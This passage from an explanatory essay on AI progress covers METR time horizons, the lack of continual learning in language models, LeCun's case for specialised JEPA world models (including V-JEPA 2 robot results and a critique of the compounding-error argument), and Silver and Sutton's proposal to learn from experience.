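where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon and β describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of nearly two hours in 2025. With h = 2 hours and, for simplicity, β = 1, a model succeeds on half of all two-hour tasks, 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon refers to the time a person would need, and the model may finish in minutes.

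GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of 50 minutes. Over those years the horizon doubled about every seven months, which is slightly more than threefold growth a year. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours. *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at tenfold a year, but discusses the suspicion that some of it is measurement noise. The task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time used to grow in step with the 50% horizon but have not kept up.

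The test has too few hard tasks to measure the newest models precisely. The time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that even its expanded set has relatively few tasks that the newest models cannot do, so the highest estimates depend on a handful of results.

The measure also does not carry over well to other kinds of work. On the Remote Labor Index, a model's success rate does not fall as projects take humans longer. The models of mid-2026 could not transcribe a piece of music or try out a real-time game, though these tasks may take a professional little time. They could finish some digital art and programming in minutes that would have taken a person hours. A horizon of 14 hours is good evidence that a model can connect many steps of a software project, which a tool for small tasks could not do, but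 it is weak evidence about whether the same model can do other work, such as designing a ring.

A newer test comes closer to a job by giving agents a full simulated working day. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that 18 models had to handle changing responsibilities for nine simulated hours and follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the others completed fewer than 20%.

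### Why a model forgets what it learned yesterday

People get better at a job over time. A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training, which normally stay fixed after release. When a user corrects the model, the correction becomes part of the input and influences the rest of the session, but it doesn't change the weights. If an editor tells the model on Monday that the magazine never prints pie charts, a new session on Tuesday starts without that instruction, and the model may well draw a pie chart. Researchers call this missing ability continual learning.

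A harness can make up for some of this. It can save the editor's rule in a file and add the file to the input of every later session. It can also include the full history or a summary of it. These methods can help a lot within a task. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored far better at unfamiliar games after its harness preserved its earlier reasoning.

Each method has a drawback. Notes contain only what the model selected, and summaries lose details that may matter later. Keeping everything takes much more computation as the input grows because, in the usual design, the network compares every token with every earlier one. TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025) reports Patel's view that going from 2 million tokens to a billion is implausible without a new design. The input would be 500 times longer and need about 250,000 (500²) times as many comparisons.

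### Does this keep AI a tool?

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thinks this gap is the main reason large companies have not rebuilt their work around language models. He spent more than a hundred hours building small tools with the models for his productions and found it hard to get humanlike labour out of them. In his view, employees are useful less because of their raw intelligence than because they take in context, notice their own failures and improve. He compares working with a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student makes one attempt and leaves, and the teacher writes instructions for the next beginner, who cannot learn to play from them however good they are.

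Epoch's design task is a small example of the same difficulty. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics but did not pick up their style. It produced a graph cluttered with information, whereas Epoch's designer drew a clean, simple chart. This only weakly supports Patel, because the models had one attempt and no feedback. A new employee might also have drawn a cluttered graph on the first day, and the test does not show whether the model would have improved with practice and feedback.

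In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel drew a further conclusion from AI companies' spending. They were paying for practice environments of the kind Andrew Ng describes, for example to teach AI to build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this would be pointless if the companies were close to a system that learns as people do, because the system could pick up such skills at work. This goes beyond Ng's point about piecemeal progress, because on Patel's account a model can have a very wide range of skills and still, like a toolbox, depend on its makers for each new one.

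The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while it works. AlphaProof and the best ARC contest entry of 2024 did this for single problems, but neither had to retain what it learned over months of varied work. This is hard because new training can damage old skills, as it did when it made some medical models worse at reading doctors' notes.

Research in 2025 made some progress on both learning new things and keeping old ones. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model read a passage, write its own study material about it and train on that. The model then answered 47.0% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with 33.5% when it had trained on the passage alone. It still gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, reduced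 this forgetting by changing only the few memory entries that a new fact activated most distinctively. For the same amount of new learning, ordinary retraining lowered a model's score on an older set of questions by 89%, compared with 11% for their method.

By 2026 researchers were also training models to learn from their own mistakes. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, the technique that Owen and Bye asked models to match, works this way. But it improves a model during training, which is different from an assistant getting better at one firm's work from week to week. Learning the passages and facts in the 2025 experiments was also simpler than learning a trade.

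Others doubt that the weights need to change at all. In a reply to Patel, the newsletter Interconnects argues that language models don't need to learn the way people do, just as they don't need to reason the way people do. They could keep improving at a job if they had enough context and a good system for storing and finding it, which makes continual learning mainly an engineering problem. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a practical advantage of keeping the knowledge outside the model. Once he has worked out how to make AI do something, "that's it, it's done." A firm has to train each new employee, but it doesn't have to train each new copy of the AI.

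This reply is convincing for knowledge that people can put into words, such as house rules, a client's preferences or the cause of last month's failure. Much office work depends on such knowledge. The reply is less convincing for a designer's eye or a researcher's sense of which finding matters, the abilities Epoch found lacking. But newer models start with more of this judgement, so they have less to learn on the job. If Epoch's October and November rounds are comparable, its top score rose from 65% to 82% between them without any model learning on the job.

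The AI company still has to train that newer model, so on this route the learning happens there rather than at the firm that uses the product. Drexler drew the same distinction between a service and the process that develops it. Patel expects a much larger effect if the service and its development merge. Copies of one model could work as accountants, programmers and researchers at the same time and pool what they learned, which no human employee can do. He thinks such a system would amount to a superintelligence even without further advances in its design.

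## LeCun's proposal: specialised systems built on world models

Yann LeCun also prefers to measure intelligence by how quickly a system learns a new job, but he thinks most of the industry is building the wrong kind of system to do well on that measure. LeCun developed the convolutional neural network, a design that phone cameras and medical scanners still use to process images, and won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) recounts that LeCun left Meta after twelve years as its chief AI scientist to found AMI Labs, a company that builds world models instead of chatbots.

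In February 2026, Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues argued that AI should specialise and that language models are a poor basis for it, a combination that fits neither of the usual camps. They want to replace AGI as the field's goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), meaning an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to François Chollet's definition of intelligence, but they refuse to call such a system general. They also reject human performance as the standard, because programs that improve by playing against themselves can surpass it without imitating anyone. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

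A "specialised" system in this proposal would start as a broad learner and become a narrow expert. A shovel is made for one job, whereas SAI would be more like a medical student who could still become a surgeon or a psychiatrist. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore expect one AI to fold proteins and another to fold laundry, even if both started from the same general knowledge.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

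The mathematical part of their case is the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Goldfeder and colleagues summarise it as the result that no single learning or search method works best for every problem. The theorem itself is stronger. If every possible problem counts equally, all methods do equally well on average. Wolpert and Macready proved this for search. In a closely related version for prediction, any two learning methods A and B satisfy

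$$\sum_{f \in F} \text{acc}(A, f) = \sum_{f \in F} \text{acc}(B, f)$$

where F is the set of all possible functions from the inputs to the outputs, and acc is a method's accuracy on inputs it has not seen.

A lamp that is either on or off each day is enough to demonstrate this. Over three days it has 2³ = 8 possible histories. Two programs take the lamp's states on Monday and Tuesday as input and predict its state on Wednesday. Repeat predicts that the lamp will stay as it was on Tuesday, and Reverse predicts that it will change.

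| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Repeat | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | right | wrong |
| off | off | on | wrong | right |
| off | on | off | wrong | right |
| off | on | on | right | wrong |
| on | off | off | right | wrong |
| on | off | on | wrong | right |
| on | on | off | wrong | right |
| on | on | on | right | wrong |

Both programs are right four times out of eight, and no program could do better. The histories come in four pairs that agree on Monday and Tuesday but differ on Wednesday. Whatever a program predicts, it is right about one member of each pair and wrong about the other.

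The usual reply is that the theorem averages over all possible problems, while real problems share structure. If a real lamp stays as it was nine days out of ten, Repeat is right 90% of the time and Reverse only 10%. More generally, objects tend to persist, and similar causes tend to have similar effects. A learner that relies on such regularities can do well in chemistry, cookery and traffic, and is at a disadvantage only in chaotic worlds unlike ours.

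So the theorem proves that a learner needs assumptions, but not that those assumptions have to be narrow. It also does not apply to Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, because the theorem requires equal weights for all environments and their measure gives simple ones more weight. Goldfeder and colleagues' second objection to such definitions is that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but learning to read prepares a person for thousands of tasks at once.

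### Limited resources

Even without the theorem, a system that concentrates on one task should beat a system of the same size and cost that also has to cover unrelated tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues point to ecology, where an organism suited to many environments never has the ideal traits for any one of them. They add that planning problems can become impossibly hard to compute in the worst case, so an agent does better by restricting the situations it must handle. A program that controls a lift, for example, only has to deal with floors, doors and waiting passengers.

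Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold. They also cite negative transfer, which the robot experiments confirmed, although learning several tasks together often helped in those same experiments.

A weakness of the argument is that it holds the budget fixed. Suppose that 100 industries can each spend $10 million on a model, and that $6 million of this would go on things every model has to learn, such as grammar, arithmetic and reading tables, leaving $4 million for the industry's own subject. If they pool their money to train a single model, it learns the common part once, and $994 million remains, or $9.94 million per subject. The numbers are invented, and the pooled model would have to fit everything into one network and would cost more to run. But the example shows how a general model can get more training in a field than that field's own specialist, which may be part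 of the reason GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT.

LeCun and his co-authors see no conflict between their proposal and Richard Sutton's warning against building human expertise into AI. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, but think the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. This distinction between built-in expertise and specialisation is fair. BloombergGPT, for example, specialised through its training text.

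### Networks that route their inputs

Many large language models already divide their work internally. They use a "mixture of experts", like the translation network that Drexler cited in support of his proposal for AI services. A small router sends each token to only one or a few of the sub-networks, or experts, in a layer. A layer with 64 experts that uses one per token can store 64 times as many parameters as a layer with a single expert of the same size, while doing about the same amount of calculation per token.

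Goldfeder and colleagues think that engineers who use this design are admitting that one set of parameters cannot handle every input well. But the experts are parts of one trained model, as in Drexler's example, and none of them need specialise in proteins or laundry.

The paper concedes that a system that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry could match a protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization" through routing or dedicated parts. But then the argument no longer favours separate systems, because a single model with experts inside it would satisfy both LeCun and the people he disagrees with.

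The remaining disagreement is mostly about who or what combines the specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues would build the strongest possible specialists and have engineers design the coordination between them when a task needs several. This approach faces the same problem as Drexler's proposal, because in current products a general model does most of the coordinating.

### Is human intelligence general?

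LeCun also denies that people are general, though they seem to be proof that one system can be. In December 2025 he said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that there was "no such thing as general intelligence" and that people feel general only because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the argument that followed.

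LeCun used chess as an example, saying that people are terrible at it because they do not have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Goldfeder and colleagues later put this more carefully, writing that Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, is good at chess only by human standards, and that it is not very hard to write a program that beats him. Tasks that people find easy, such as walking across a room, have been hard for machines. This pattern, called Moravec's paradox, suggests that evolution prepared people for a particular range of tasks.

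Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the kind of problems it learns from. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, theoretical computers that can run any program, and so could learn anything computable if given enough time, memory and data. On chess, he found it more remarkable that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

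Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right about the fraction. Ten switches have 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 settings, so there are 2<sup>1,024</sup>, or about 10<sup>308</sup>, possible rules for which settings turn on a light. No brain could represent more than a tiny fraction of these rules. But almost all of them are lists with no pattern, and no one needs to be able to learn them.

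Hassabis's point about Turing machines is weaker than it sounds. An empty laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but nobody would call it intelligent, because someone has to find the program first. His point about inventing chess is better, since people learned to design aircraft even though evolution did not prepare them for it. LeCun's view is also compatible with AGI in its usual sense, an AI with human breadth. If human abilities are specialised, a machine could have the same specialisation and still do what a person can do.

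### The argument from compounding errors

LeCun agrees that language models are useful, but he does not think they will reach real intelligence. Tech Brew (2025) quotes his forecast that within three to five years world models would be the dominant design and "nobody in their right mind" would use language models of the current type.

Many researchers shared his doubts about the industry's direction at the time. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since changed their methods as well as increasing scale. They use much more reinforcement learning, and they run models in harnesses that preserve memory, so later progress does not show whether scale alone would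 have been enough.

LeCun's best-known technical argument is that a language model's errors accumulate because it writes one token at a time, each based on the ones before. In a lecture at Harvard in 2024, he expressed this as

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

where e is the chance that a token takes the answer off course and n is the number of tokens. With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has a 36.6% chance of being correct. At 1,000 tokens, about a page and a half of text, the chance is 0.004%, or about one in 23,000. Goldfeder and colleagues repeat the argument and conclude that such models are brittle in long tasks.

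The arithmetic is right, but the formula assumes that errors are independent. Suppose a model gets 99 out of 100 answers completely right, but misunderstands the last question and gets every token of its reply wrong. Its average error rate is also 1%, but it has a 99% chance of a correct answer at any length. Real errors probably lie between these extremes. A model that has understood a question is likely to get most of the following tokens right, and many token choices, such as "big" instead of "large", don't affect whether an answer is correct.

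The other assumption, that no error is ever corrected, matters even more. A language model cannot delete a token, but it can write that its last step was wrong and try again, as reasoning models often do. Let r be the chance, at each step after a mistake, that the model notices the mistake and gets back on course. In a long task, the share of time it spends on course then approaches

$$\frac{r}{r+e}$$

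which does not depend on the length of the task. With e = 1% and r = 20%, the model is on course 95% of the time. With r = 0.1%, it is on course only 9% of the time. LeCun's formula describes the special case in which r is zero.

An outside check helps in a similar way. Suppose a task of 1,000 steps is divided into ten blocks of 100, and a program rejects every faulty block. Each block succeeds 36.6% of the time, so it takes 2.7 attempts on average, and the whole task takes about 27 block attempts. Without the checks, the model would have to attempt the entire task about 23,000 times. Such checks could let a language model contribute to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that ran to 17 million lines of checked code.

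Models did not fail more often on longer Remote Labor Index projects than on shorter ones, which also counts against the formula, though a project's length in human hours is only a rough guide to the number of steps. However, models are often poor at noticing their own mistakes. When they worked out the laws of an invented physics, their reviews usually missed their errors. The argument therefore identifies a real danger in work where feedback is rare or misleading, but it does not establish a limit on what language models can do.

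LeCun's criticism may be narrower than that. According to French Tech Journal, he and Gary Marcus have said they meant a "pure LLM" when they described the technology's limitations. The leading systems of 2026 also use reinforcement learning, tools and external memory. If the criticism applies only to models without these additions, it does not apply to the systems most people now have in mind.

### What the alternative encodes and predicts

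LeCun thinks of intelligence as the ability to predict the consequences of one's actions and use those predictions to plan. Children learn to do this largely by watching the world. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, he argued that a four-year-old has learned more about the world in this way than the biggest chatbot has from all the text online.

Learning from video by predicting the next picture pixel by pixel, as a language model predicts the next word, is difficult because much of any picture is unpredictable. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of every blade of grass in a field and every leaf on a tree. A network that has to draw each leaf uses capacity on details that do not matter for catching a ball in front of the tree.

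LeCun's answer, which he proposed in 2022, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It has two main parts. An encoder turns an observation, such as a camera image, into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it. A predictor takes this embedding and an action and forecasts the embedding of the next observation. No part of the system draws a picture. In slightly simplified form, *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives the quantity that training makes as small as possible, on average over the recorded data:

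$$\lVert P(E(o_k), a_k) - E(o_{k+1}) \rVert^2 + \lambda R(E)$$

Here o<sub>k</sub> is the observation at step k, a<sub>k</sub> is the action, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. The first term measures how far the forecast is from the encoding of the actual next observation.

Without the second term, the encoder could describe every image with the same numbers. The predictor would then always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. R penalises it, which pushes the embeddings of different images apart, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To prevent collapse, V-JEPA 2 instead takes its targets from a second copy of the encoder, which is updated slowly to follow the first. Training cannot adjust this copy directly to make the targets easier to predict.

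Text prediction and JEPA are both forms of self-supervised learning, in which the training targets come from the data itself rather than from human labels. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of learning made GPT models possible. They object to predicting tokens or pixels, but they do not insist on JEPA, because they think research suffers when everyone works on one design.

### How it plans

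V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group built at Meta, controls a robot arm in four steps:

1. The encoder describes the current camera image and a picture of the goal.
2. The system draws 800 possible actions at random and predicts the embedding that each would lead to.
3. It keeps the actions whose predicted results are closest to the goal, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats this ten times.
4. The robot carries out the chosen action, takes a new picture and starts again.

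The distance between the two embeddings is the sum of the differences between their corresponding numbers. Suppose two numbers were enough to describe where a cup is, and the goal is (8, 2). If the model predicts (3, 2) after a push to the left and (7, 3) after a push to the right, the distances are 5 and 2, so the robot pushes to the right. A real embedding in V-JEPA 2 has 1,408 numbers for each of 256 image patches.

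No one has to tell such a system how to do the task, because it can use the same predictor to pursue any goal that a picture can show. LeCun therefore expects world models to adapt quickly. For example, a system that has learned how cups move does not need new demonstrations to put a cup somewhere else.

### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

Assran and colleagues trained the encoder on more than a million hours of Internet video. They hid parts of each clip, and the network had to predict the embeddings of the hidden parts. The network learned how things look and move, but not what effects a robot's actions have. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, and called this second version V-JEPA 2-AC.

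They tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, a robot model trained to imitate more than a million pooled recordings and then the same collection of arm recordings. The table gives success rates averaged over the two laboratories, with ten attempts per task in each.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a position | 100% | 100% |
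| Grasping a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasping a box | 25% | 0% |
| Moving while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Moving while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Picking up and placing a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Picking up and placing a box | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2-AC learned from failed attempts as well as successful ones. This is an advantage of predicting consequences over imitation, because a failed grasp is a bad example to copy but still shows what happens when the gripper closes in the wrong place.

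In one of the laboratories, Assran and colleagues also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, and V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds. Picking up an object and placing it took 18 actions, so an attempt took Cosmos more than an hour and V-JEPA 2-AC about five minutes. Cosmos never completed that task, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded 80% of the time with the cup and 50% with the box. Both models succeeded only 20% of the time at grasping the box.

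The model's own developers ran these small tests, and they helped the robot in ways the percentages do not reflect. For picking and placing, they supplied three pictures: the robot holding the object, the object near its destination, and the finished result. They also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked well. By 2026 the language-based robot model π0.7 was folding shirts with an arm it had never used for laundry. That is much harder than moving a cup, but no one has compared the two models directly.

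Other results in the same work fit poorly with the argument for specialising. The encoder learned from general video, but with a small added network it beat earlier systems designed for the task at predicting a cook's action one second ahead. Its five guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the previous best, a model with 8 billion parameters. Assran and colleagues also connected the encoder to a language model, and the combination answered questions about videos better than other models of its size, so LeCun's approach can evidently work together with the one he rejects.

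### Planning further ahead

The compounding-error argument applies to world models too. To plan several steps ahead, a JEPA feeds its own predictions back into the predictor, and Assran and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy falls as this is repeated. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with their length. Taking a new picture after every action corrects some of the errors, but a language model can correct errors in the same way by reading the result of each program it runs.

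A world model can predict well and still plan badly, as the hobby project *LeMario* (Bai, 2026) shows. Bai rebuilt a small JEPA and trained it on the video game *Super Mario Bros.* The model predicted the next five frames better than strong alternatives and could move Mario to nearby goals. When the goal was further into the level, it could not reliably get Mario over the first large obstacle. A likely reason is that two situations can have similar embeddings even when it takes many moves to get from one to the other, just as a house across a river can be close by but a long walk away.

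LeCun's remedy is to plan at several levels. DoNews' *反对Agent，反对RSI，杨立昆新模型反对当下一切AI叙事* (2026) gives the example of someone travelling from Beijing to Shanghai, who first decides to take the train, then how to get to the station, and only at the end where to put their feet. H-JEPA, a design from AMI Labs, stacks several JEPAs to plan this way. The top one predicts far ahead in little detail and passes a rough goal down to the next. With only one level, a JEPA succeeded just 18% of the time in a simulated maze.

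*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, divides planning between two levels. The upper model proposes situations that the robot could reach from its present one, and the lower model finds the actions to get there. The paper reports a 135% gain over single-level planning on long tasks and a 38.5% improvement over the best planners of other kinds.

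Other groups have made the planning itself better and faster. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains the world model together with a policy that suggests promising actions. It succeeded on 89.7% of tasks that involve a lot of contact with objects, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and on 46.2% of long tasks, compared with 10.9%. *Fast-JEPA* (Chen, 2026) predicts the outcome of a complete sequence of actions at once instead of feeding predictions back into the model. It succeeded 96.5% of the time on four standard tasks, and 73.8% of the time when conditions changed during the test in ways the model had not trained for.

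This is fast progress for a single year, but only on control tasks. The standard ones include pushing a T-shaped block, moving a jointed arm to a target and finding the way between two rooms. A planner's success at these is very little evidence about whether the same design could learn accountancy or chemistry.

### What AMI Labs has shown

In March 2026, AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in its first large funding round, at a valuation of $3.5 billion. It says it aims to build systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are controllable and safe. It names factories, robots, wearable devices and healthcare as likely uses.

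By late 2026 the company had produced research but no product that would test LeCun's larger claim. Michael Rabbat, its head of world models, told a conference in September that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Begeek's *World models* (2026) suggests that such companies keep their plans secret so that competitors cannot copy them. French Tech Journal mentions an AMI planner that picked up and placed objects successfully 70% of the time without additional training data. V-JEPA 2-AC had achieved about the same rate a year earlier, although the tests may have differed.

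Some of the company's research addresses adaptation more directly. LeCun and colleagues at New York University developed a world model that adjusts itself while it plans, for example when an object weighs less than expected (NYU CDS, *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training*, 2026). If this works on a large scale, it would provide some of the adaptability that language models lack because they start each session with the same fixed weights.

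Developers are still building world models that generate pictures. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a single model for text, images, video and three-dimensional scenes. The company says the model reconstructs real places better than the best models built only for that purpose. π0.7 also worked better when an image generator drew the next stage of a task for it. These results show that a model can predict pixels and still be useful for acting in the world, though they do not refute LeCun's argument that drawing every leaf is wasteful.

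Language models can also form simple world models, as GPT-6 Astra did in its notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games. LeCun could fairly answer that a grid of coloured cells is much easier to describe in symbols than a kitchen. His case is therefore strongest for physical skills, which are hard to learn from text, and weakest for mathematics, programming and office work, where language models have advanced most.

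### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton also think imitating people is a dead end, but they would replace it with trial and reward. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that human text can teach a machine what people already know but cannot take it much further, and that the supply of good text is running out. They want agents to learn mainly from their own actions over months or years, with rewards based on measurable results. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's sleep and heart rate instead of from ratings of its advice. LeCun's models, by contrast, get most of their knowledge by watching and need no rewards. Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion to build a system that learns without human data, according to PulseAugur.

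Recent progress supports part of their argument. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems greatly improved both AlphaProof and the general reasoning models, but all of these had first learned from human-written text. The clearest successes of learning from experience alone are still in board games, where a program can play itself millions of times and the rules determine who has won.
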